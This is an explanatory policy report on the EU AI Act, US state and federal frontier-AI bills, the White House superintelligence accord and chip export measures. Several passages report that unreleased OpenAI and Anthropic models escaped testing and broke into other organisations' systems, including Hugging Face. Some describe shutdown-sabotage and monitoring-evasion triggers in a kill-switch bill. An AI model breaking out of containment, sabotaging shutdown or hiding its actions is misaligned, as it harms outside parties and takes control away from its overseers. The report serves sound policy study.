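The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal followed the pattern of EU product-safety law and sorted AI systems by purpose. It banned a few uses, put strict duties on a longer list of high-risk uses, required companies to disclose chatbots and deepfakes, and left almost everything else alone. Sorting by purpose suited software with one job, but a model that could write a poem, screen a job application and repair code had no single purpose, so the proposal barely touched the companies that made such models.

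The Council, where the member states' governments sit, and the European Parliament tried to fix this. The Council's text of December 2022 extended some duties to general-purpose AI, and Parliament's text of June 2023 put duties directly on model developers. In November 2023, shortly before the final negotiating session, France, Germany and Italy objected. They wanted the law to regulate uses of AI and leave the models to codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. They feared stricter rules would hold back European developers such as France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha, which were already behind their American rivals.

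In December 2023 the negotiators agreed on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most powerful. The three governments got the code they wanted, but companies now use it to show that they meet binding duties.

The Commission's proposal for the AI Act excluded systems with an exclusively military purpose, and so did Parliament's version. The governments in the Council also wanted to exclude national security, since the EU treaties make it each state's sole responsibility, and the final Act excludes both.

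### What each tier covers

| Tier | Examples | Which problem it reaches | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Social scoring; building face databases by scraping the internet | Societal harm | Since February 2025; two newer bans since December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses | Hiring, credit and policing; safety parts of products such as medical devices | Societal harm | December 2027 for listed uses; August 2028 for products |
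| Transparency duties | Chatbots, deepfakes and other AI-generated content | Societal harm | Since August 2, 2026 |
| All general-purpose models | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Mainly societal harm | Since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | Assessing and reducing large-scale dangers | Existential risk and some societal harm | Since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |

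The high-risk tier is the core of the original proposal. As Prabhakar and colleagues summarise it, the maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document it, allow for human oversight and keep monitoring it after sale.

Only the systemic-risk tier deals with loss of control. According to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, developers in this tier must assess and reduce dangers that include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offences, harmful manipulation, and AI that operates outside meaningful human control. The voluntary Code of Practice describes how. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reports that a developer that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to identify the risks, test for them, decide in advance what level is acceptable, keep a model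 off the market if its risk exceeds that level, and give independent evaluators access to the model.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code. X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A company that does not sign must still meet the Act's duties and find another way to show that it does.

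No tier addresses rivalry between states. Competition has influenced the Act only from outside, as a reason to weaken it.

### One model, civilian and military customers

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current Article 2(3), which protects each member state's powers over national security, whatever kind of body exercises them, including a private contractor. The Act's exclusion for purely military and security systems applies only "where and in so far" as companies sell them, or anyone uses them, for those purposes. It also covers systems sold only outside the EU if only armies or security services use their output in the EU.

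The words "in so far" matter most for a dual-use product, because they mean that the exclusion applies to each activity separately. With the imaginary frontier model, the Act covers the employer's hiring tool but not the army's planning tool. If the army later lends that tool to the police, the Act then covers it, because Recital 24, part of the Act's official explanation of its own articles, treats law enforcement as a civilian purpose.

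The exclusion refers to AI systems, and the Act treats general-purpose models as a separate category. The developer therefore keeps its model-level duties as long as it sells the model to civilians. An army that buys the commercial version gets a model whose developer has had to look for dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of control. The Act does not require anyone to assess what the army then does with the model.

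A model trained for only one army would probably escape even these duties, because its developer might never place it on the market as the Act defines it, and the government could invoke its power over national security. It could be argued that the duties still apply because the exclusion doesn't mention models, but the EU's Court of Justice, which has final authority to interpret the Act, has not ruled on the point.

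### Counting calculations to find dangerous models

Regulators can't easily measure how dangerous a model is before it is built, so the Act uses computing power as a stand-in. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplications). A chip performing a million billion of these per second would need about 317 years to reach the threshold, and 10,000 such chips working together would need about 12 days.

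A developer can estimate this number before training starts, and a regulator can check it against records. But it measures computing power rather than capability, and better training methods let later developers reach the same capability with less computing power. The Act partly accounts for this. The Commission can change the threshold, and it can place a model below the threshold in the tier on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model doesn't pose such risks.

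All of this applies only to general-purpose models. As a rough test, the Commission's 2025 guidelines count a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language.

### A protein model that may not count

In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues tested these definitions on ESM3, a family of models that design proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and ESM3 fills in the rest. They went through the seven steps of a biological attack, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They call this judgement subjective, and other researchers they cite think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real danger.

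Even if ESM3 is dangerous, it seems to fall outside the Act's systemic-risk tier because it may not count as a general-purpose model. The Act says such a model must have "significant generality" and be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but doesn't explain whether many tasks within biology are enough. One recital suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, should qualify, and the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion. But the guidelines suggest that ESM3 doesn't qualify, since it doesn't generate human language and their examples of models outside the rules include one trained to model physical systems.

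ESM3 doesn't reach the systemic-risk threshold for computing power either. Qureshi and colleagues attribute 1.07 × 10^24 operations, about a tenth of the threshold, to its smallest version, but ESM3's developers reported that figure for the largest, which has 98 billion parameters. The smallest version, which is the easiest to misuse because anyone can download it, must have needed far less.

The Commission could not simply designate ESM3, because it can designate only general-purpose models. Yet the criteria it must use mention biological sequences as a type of input, which suggests that legislators had models like ESM3 in mind. The guidelines aren't binding and call for case-by-case assessment, so the Commission could read the definition of a general-purpose model more broadly without a new law.

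### Models that stay inside the company

Developers often use their strongest models internally before selling them. Pistillo (2026) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. Developers also use such models to help build the next ones, and some researchers expect loss of control to begin there. Pistillo calls it an open question whether the Act covers internal use.

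There is a fairly good argument that the Act covers internal AI *systems*. It applies when a company puts a system into service, which includes supplying it for the company's "own use in the Union", so an unreleased coding agent that engineers use in a Dublin office could qualify. But the duties to assess systemic risks concern *models*, and the Act applies to developers that place a model on the market, which means supplying it commercially.

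Both sides can cite Recital 97. It exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But it also provides that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

Article 2 also excludes systems and models built and used solely for scientific research and development, along with any research, testing or development before a product reaches the market. A developer could argue that a model that helps design its successor is being used for research, but a regulator could answer that research for a future product isn't solely scientific.

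Whether the law covers models under test became a practical question in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that such models had broken into other organisations' systems. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think the research exemption puts testing outside the law. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules don't apply during testing but do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

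The Act gives this view some support, because its exclusion for testing doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. An escape isn't a planned test, though, so a court might disagree. Even if the Commission wins, a model could run inside a laboratory without any duty under the Act until its containment failed, when the law would be most needed but could do little to help.

### The 2026 revision

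The high-risk rules for listed uses such as hiring were due to apply on August 2, 2026. On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them in a wider package to simplify digital law (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). A dispute over the rules for products delayed an agreement in April 2026 (Mondaq, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The amendment entered into force on July 27, six days before the old deadline.

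The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the date for listed uses by sixteen months, to December 2, 2027, and the date for products by a year, to August 2, 2028. Its main reason is that the technical standards companies were to follow to show compliance weren't ready, and many countries had been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise them. The legislators concluded that keeping the original schedule would have raised costs without good reason, and maintained that the changes would not reduce protection.

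More than a hundred civil-society groups and trade unions had opposed the wider package in November 2025 as a rollback of digital rights. The case against the delay is that it leaves people without promised safeguards against systems the EU itself considers high-risk, and rewards governments for missing their own deadlines.

An exemption for older systems strengthens the critics' case. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt unless its design changes significantly. If a company sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies to private employers for years without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the delay extends it to another sixteen months of products. Ordinary discrimination law still protects job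 applicants, though they would have to prove their case without the documentation the Act would have required.

The revision also added a ban, in force since December 2, 2026, on systems that create realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It covers systems made for this purpose and any others that foreseeably and repeatably produce such material because their makers haven't taken reasonable precautions. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

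### Enforcement so far

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and AI systems that a company builds on its own model. National authorities supervise most other systems. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents from model developers, commission independent evaluations with access to source code, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these among the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over frontier AI.

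The AI Office began using its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office asked some developers about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. It also wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

The Commission then sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the escapes. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission plans formal proceedings against both companies, possibly as early as December 2026 (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Some of Bloomberg's sources suggested that it could get around the research exemption by treating the escapes as a failure to assess risks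 during internal research.

The AI Office is small for this work. In July it had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, and the Commission had proposed hiring 38 more. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That would leave fewer people for the hundreds of ordinary products that cause most of the societal harm, though national authorities are responsible for most of those products.

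### The four tests

The Act covers societal harm in detail and existential risk through a single tier, with gaps for some specialised models, such as those for biology, and perhaps for unreleased models used internally. Better drafting could close these gaps. The Act covers neither military use nor rivalry between states, and no single EU law could cover defence, because the treaties leave national security to the member states.

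A comprehensive statute can still conflict with older laws. Industrial machines were subject both to the Act and to an older machinery law, and the two overlapped so much that legislators revising the Act moved the AI requirements for machines into the machinery law. The Act also conflicts with foreign rules, such as the licence requirement for European auditors in the American order of June 2026.

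It is still unclear whether the Act can be enforced. Large developers have answered the AI Office's requests, and OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the escapes before making them public. But most of these companies are American, and President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. After the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, he warned that it would pay "a very big price". A large fine under the AI Act could turn into a trade dispute, and the Commission has not yet had to decide whether to risk one.

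The Act passed the European Parliament by 523 votes to 46, after almost three years of negotiation and with national security left out. This is evidence that a broad law can win a majority, at least in Europe. The revision suggests that breadth makes a law harder to implement. Legislators postponed the high-risk rules, which needed standards for many industries and supervisors in 27 countries. The rules for general-purpose models, which France, Germany and Italy had resisted in 2023, concern a few dozen companies and one main supervisor. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that their dates did not change.

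## American laws and bills on the safety of advanced models

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's rules for general-purpose models. A few states have passed laws on catastrophic risk from AI, and Congress has mostly debated whether to override them. Supporters of an override usually point to China, while opponents often point to harm to children and workers.

### California's veto and the laws that followed

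In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent AI from causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and more than $100 million of computing power. The 10,000 chips that would reach the EU's threshold in about 12 days would take about 116 days to reach the bill's.

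Before training such a model, a company would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down completely. The company could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster. Outside auditors would have checked its compliance every year, and the state's attorney general could have sued it.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government and that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Anthropic concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

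In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly to sorting models by size, though he also noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data. ESM3, the protein model that falls below the EU's threshold, supports his point about specialised models. His point about critical decisions concerns societal harm, whereas the bill addressed catastrophic risk. A bill that covered both would have met this objection, but it would also have applied to many ordinary products, as the EU AI Act does.

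Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which mainly requires disclosure. It keeps the 10^26 threshold and puts most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state's emergency services office about serious safety incidents within 15 days. They may not punish employees who report dangers.

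SB 53 does not require audits or shutdowns, and it does not ban the release of dangerous models. The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties. As enacted, SB 53 treats loss of control as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone. The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 injured nobody, so it might not have been reportable.

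New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it close to SB 53, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. The law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, fines repeat offenders up to $3 million, and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The duties begin on January 1, 2027.

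Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, the only one of the three state measures to require third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Illinois governor was expected to sign it in June, and by July the sponsors of a federal bill were listing it among the state laws they wanted to override.

### Whether Congress should override the states

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium that would have blocked most state AI laws, with a narrow exemption for criminal law. Senator Ted Cruz's version omitted that exemption, according to the Center for American Progress (2025), an advocacy institute that opposed the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for laws that protect children. She then decided these exceptions were too weak and moved to delete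 the whole provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

The vote showed that concern about competition with China was not enough to pass a moratorium that offered no federal rules in return. It is weaker evidence of how senators would vote on a narrower override of state laws, because they had many reasons to reject this one, including a wish to protect their own states' laws on deepfakes and children's safety.

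President Trump then tried to achieve much the same through executive power. In a December 2025 order, he directed the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue, and his counterparts in 22 states and Washington, D.C., also objected. By June 2026 the effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A president can threaten a state's funding or tell federal lawyers to challenge its laws, but cannot cancel those laws by executive order.

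In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for a national AI law, asking it to protect children, keep electricity costs down, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the framework would leave states free to enforce general child-protection laws, including those against AI-generated sexual abuse material. It would also require AI services that minors are likely to use to reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. These are mostly societal harms, and the White House seems to have learned from the failed moratorium that a law overriding state rules needs to include some protections.

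Sen. Marsha Blackburn's own proposal goes further in combining the problems. It would regulate platforms and chatbots that children use and set up a programme in the Department of Energy to evaluate advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control, according to a summary from her office.

The administration and its allies argue that rules that differ from state to state would slow American companies. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws" (MeriTalk, *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

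Defenders of state laws reply that Congress wants to remove rules without replacing them. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told MeriTalk that state lawmakers had protected families for two decades while Congress stalled. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, opposes any federal override of state authority over AI. The Center for American Progress says any limit on the states must come with enforceable federal protections.

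The argument that companies face a patchwork of state laws is fairly weak for frontier models so far. California and New York share their main thresholds, so a developer that complies with one state's law has done much of what the other requires. The argument is stronger for hiring software and chatbots, because many states have written their own rules. Yet the leading federal bill would override the frontier-model laws and leave most rules on the use of AI alone, so it would remove differences where there are fewest. A stricter law in another large state would strengthen the argument for frontier models, and companies may want an override mainly to prevent such a law.

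### A federal bill narrows

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years while letting states regulate how people use them. It also covered workforce research, AI education and whistleblowers. ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) reports that it would have doubled the fines for several kinds of fraud committed with AI.

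Two industry associations supported the draft, but unions and consumer groups objected to the override. The Democratic co-chairs of a House commission on AI said that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a much narrower bill that deals only with frontier models.

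The FRONTIER Act uses the same training threshold as California, but its duties rise with a company's size over the previous three years. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three levels:

- Every developer of a frontier model must publish a report on it and notify the Commerce Department of critical safety incidents.
- A developer that also has over $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development must publish a safety plan, follow it and pay for an independent audit every year.
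- A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending must also give a licensed verification organisation continuing access to its records.

Spending is a sensible measure here because a laboratory can build a dangerous model long before earning much from it. The bill also counts any loss of control as an incident, even if nobody gets hurt, so it covers escapes that SB 53 might miss.

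Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), verifiers must judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. For example, a model with a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster has an expected loss of $10 billion, so it would pass if its expected benefits were $11 billion. The bill gives no method for estimating either number, and there is no agreed dollar value for human extinction. A company could also argue that a lead over China is one of its model's benefits, so competition with China could weaken the test.

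The Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds by regulation but, unlike the European Commission, could not lower them as training becomes more efficient.

If a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary would need a new finding to renew a final order. Anyone who defied an order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day. The EU AI Act may lack a similar power over internal use.

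In November, after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. According to Lau and colleagues, it would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not signed on. Under the revision, California and Illinois could go further than Congress, but developers would still have to follow the strictest state's rules. Uniform rules were much of what the bill offered Republicans, so Trahan may have given up some of their votes to keep Democratic ones.

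### The federal proposals side by side

| Proposal | Trigger | Duty | Enforcer | Effect on state law | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2026 | A planned public release | None; developers may share models with the government first | None | None of its own | No limits reported |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Training above 10^26 operations; more duties for bigger companies | Reports, safety plans, audits; obeying emergency orders | Commerce Department, federal and state attorneys general | Bars new state duties on frontier-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Lawful federal activity does not count as a catastrophic risk |
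| FRONTIER Act, November outline | As in July, plus recursive self-improvement | More reporting; audits of self-improvement | As in July | Overrides only weaker state laws | No change reported |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million in computing power and at least $500 million a year in revenue from the system | Ability to limit or shut down the system; obeying emergency orders | Department of Homeland Security | No override reported | No exclusion reported, but the revenue test leaves out purely military systems |
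| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, or advanced AI in general for the pause | Never building superintelligence; pausing other advanced AI until rules exist | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | No override reported | No exclusion in the sponsors' summary |

The June order is the only one of these that has taken effect. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes it as a voluntary process for developers to show their models to the government before release, so a developer that fears losing time to a rival can decline.

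None of the bills sets rules for how armed forces use AI. The FRONTIER Act, like SB 53, excludes certain dangers rather than certain products. A company that sells one model to both a bank and the army must still assess whether the model could help a terrorist build a weapon, but it need not count deaths that the army lawfully causes with the model. An agency that trained a frontier model itself would probably have no duties under the FRONTIER Act, because the bill covers developers operating in commerce.

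### A switch and a ban

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would require companies to be able to block users, disable particular abilities, reduce a system's computing power or shut it down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so. The government would not have a switch of its own, as Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains. The Secretary could issue an order if a system sabotaged a shutdown instruction, hid its actions from monitoring, or caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. The response would have to be proportionate to the danger.

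The bill might not have applied to the break-in that inspired it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it covers only incidents outside structured testing and only systems that a company offers to others. The OpenAI models involved were unreleased and escaped during a test. The FRONTIER Act would fit such a case better because it covers internal use.

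Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government was very unlikely to act fast enough to stop an intrusion. He also warned that companies might meet the official standard and then stop competing on safety. His point about speed applies mainly to government orders, because a company that has built a way to cut off its system can use it without waiting for Washington. But a switch cannot stop models that people have already downloaded, including Chinese ones.

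A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new department had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building a system and get approval before releasing it. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be dissolved.

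The definition of superintelligence changed within weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The version they introduced on September 23, quoted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers systems that exceed human performance across most domains. Models already match skilled people on many tasks, so the earlier wording might have banned products on sale. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, which a regulator would have to judge without a past case for comparison.

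Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged that some critics reject a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. To address this objection, the bill would make such agreements American policy and use export controls to keep others from building superintelligence in the meantime. It thus relies on export controls to enforce a worldwide ban, though some proposals for global cooperation count them as a cause of rivalry.

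The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. House Speaker Mike Johnson had already said that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium on AI development would mean "we will lose our edge to China" (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

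### The White House accord

Self-regulation became the administration's official answer on September 29, 2026, when Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine describes four layers of controls for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

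- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. This includes cyber, biological and chemical dangers and unintended hacking.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator tests the controls.
- A committee of independent board members receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

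The design resembles financial auditing at large companies, where the people who keep the books do not audit them. But financial auditors work to legal standards, and a company that files false accounts can face prosecution. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no legal requirements and has no penalties. It allows for the measures to be written into law later, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

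Attendees reacted differently to the accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility. Gan's model, in which audits lower the risk without slowing the race, is closer to Amodei's view. Even that benefit depends on companies acting on what the auditors find, and critics have reason to doubt that they will. Sanders and Casar point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each promised to halt or delay development if safeguards fell behind, and then kept going.

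### Amodei's plan to pace development

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed Amodei's September call for slower development. In November Amodei, who opposes a general pause, set out a plan for legislation in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under the plan, frontier developers would have to assess risks, let outsiders test their models and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block training runs that it judged too risky. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

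The waiting period targets the feedback loop in which better models speed up the development of still better ones. Suppose a company finishes a much stronger model every 150 days and would normally start using it immediately to develop its successor. With a 75-day wait, the company would have to use the older model for that work for half of each cycle, and people could test the new one during that time. The rule would cost a company less than a ban on release because it would not limit ordinary sales.

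Axios reported in December that Sacks had dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture". The term means rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, for example because only the largest can afford to comply. The suspicion is reasonable because Amodei's company, Anthropic, leads the field. A power to block training would protect Anthropic if officials used it mostly against newcomers.

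Whether safety rules protect leading companies from competition depends largely on which developers they bind. A waiting period that applies only after a big jump in capability slows the leader and gives the others time to catch up. The FRONTIER Act likewise puts its heaviest duties on the biggest companies, which its sponsors present as a way to spare smaller ones. Licences or inspections for every developer would be easier to criticise as regulatory capture.

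Even if the large companies would profit from slowing down, the plan could still make people safer. Fudenberg and Koh describe a case in which two firms would both earn more by slowing down together. A law that bound them to do so would raise their profits and lower the risk of disaster. The plan is weaker on competition with China, because an American law would not bind Chinese developers, who could use the wait to catch up.

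### What was law in early December 2026

California's SB 53 was in force. New York had enacted the RAISE Act, whose duties would take effect in a few weeks, and Illinois had its audit law. The federal government had only executive orders, the voluntary accord and older general laws that also apply to AI.

The other measures were still proposals. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but its revision existed only as an outline. The kill-switch bill was still in committee, though Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their leadership, wanted it passed before the new Congress met in January. Bills that do not pass by then lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them.

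From January, Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, which means up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on December 4 that legislators have also not agreed on whether a federal law should override state ones. In it, Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested that Democrats align their bills with the White House's March framework. But that framework is mostly about children, electricity bills and free speech, and Democrats would still have to persuade voters who worry about losing control of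 AI that such a law was enough.

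## Chip exports, military limits and committee divisions in Congress

Congress has no committee for AI. Most of the work on a bill happens in committees that each cover a fixed set of subjects. A committee can hold hearings on a bill it receives, rewrite it or ignore it. A bill that touches several subjects can go to several committees, and any of them can hold it up.

| Committee | Its part of AI | Recent example |
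|---|---|---|
| House Energy and Commerce; Senate Commerce | Products and consumer protection | The FRONTIER Act, in the House |
| House Science | Federal research and technology programmes | Most of the Great American AI Act |
| House Foreign Affairs | Export controls | The AI OVERWATCH Act |
| Senate Banking | Export controls | Questioning the head of the chip maker Nvidia |
| Armed Services, in both chambers | Military use | Rules for autonomous weapons |
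| House Intelligence | Spying and foreign threats | The American AI Security Act, shared with Energy and Commerce |

The House and Senate divide subjects among their committees differently. A bill on chip exports needs the support of the Foreign Affairs Committee in the House and the Banking Committee in the Senate.

As a single bill, the Great American AI Act would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Its sponsors split it up instead. Eleven bills carrying most of its contents cleared the Science Committee in July, and the safety rules went to Energy and Commerce as the FRONTIER Act. By mid-September none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Jay Obernolte, one of the sponsors, said the pieces might be recombined for a vote in December.

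Splitting a bill among committees lets each one judge the part it knows best, but it makes bargaining harder. A member who would accept safety audits in return for research money can't easily make that trade when different committees handle the two.

### Why AI measures end up in the defence bill

The National Defense Authorization Act sets military policy for the coming year. The version for fiscal year 2027 includes a pay rise for service members, and few members of Congress want to explain a vote against that. Eastland notes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Congress has passed such a bill every year for the last half century.

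An AI measure that might never get a vote alone can get one as part of the defence bill. The House and the Senate each write a version of the bill, and negotiators merge the two. Members of Congress, and then the president, must accept or reject the result as a whole. President Trump has often said that AI needs little regulation, but to stop an AI measure in the bill he would have to veto all of it.

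Adding chip measures to the defence bill avoids the crowded legislative calendar, but the chairs of the committees responsible can still block them. This year's measures needed the agreement of those chairs and the leaders of both chambers. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of Senate Banking, was the last to agree, on December 3. The talks are private, and companies and the White House can lobby against a provision before the public sees the text. In 2025 negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American companies priority over Chinese ones in buying AI chips, after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. The act's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says Nvidia spent $5 million on the campaign.

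Legislating on AI through defence bills favours some problems over others. Chip sales to China and autonomous weapons fit naturally in such bills, but a rule on hiring software would be much harder to justify including.

### The chip measures of 2026

In early December 2026 three chip bills were close to entering the final defence package:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop Nvidia and other American companies from selling their most advanced AI chips to China and other "countries of concern". It would also try to keep Chinese firms from using such chips remotely in foreign data centres.
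- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track the location of advanced chips sent abroad, or to monitor the stock of them, so that buyers could not quietly pass them on.
- The MATCH Act concerns the machines that make chips. American officials would first negotiate with allies, and the government would then impose controls on foreign suppliers such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan.

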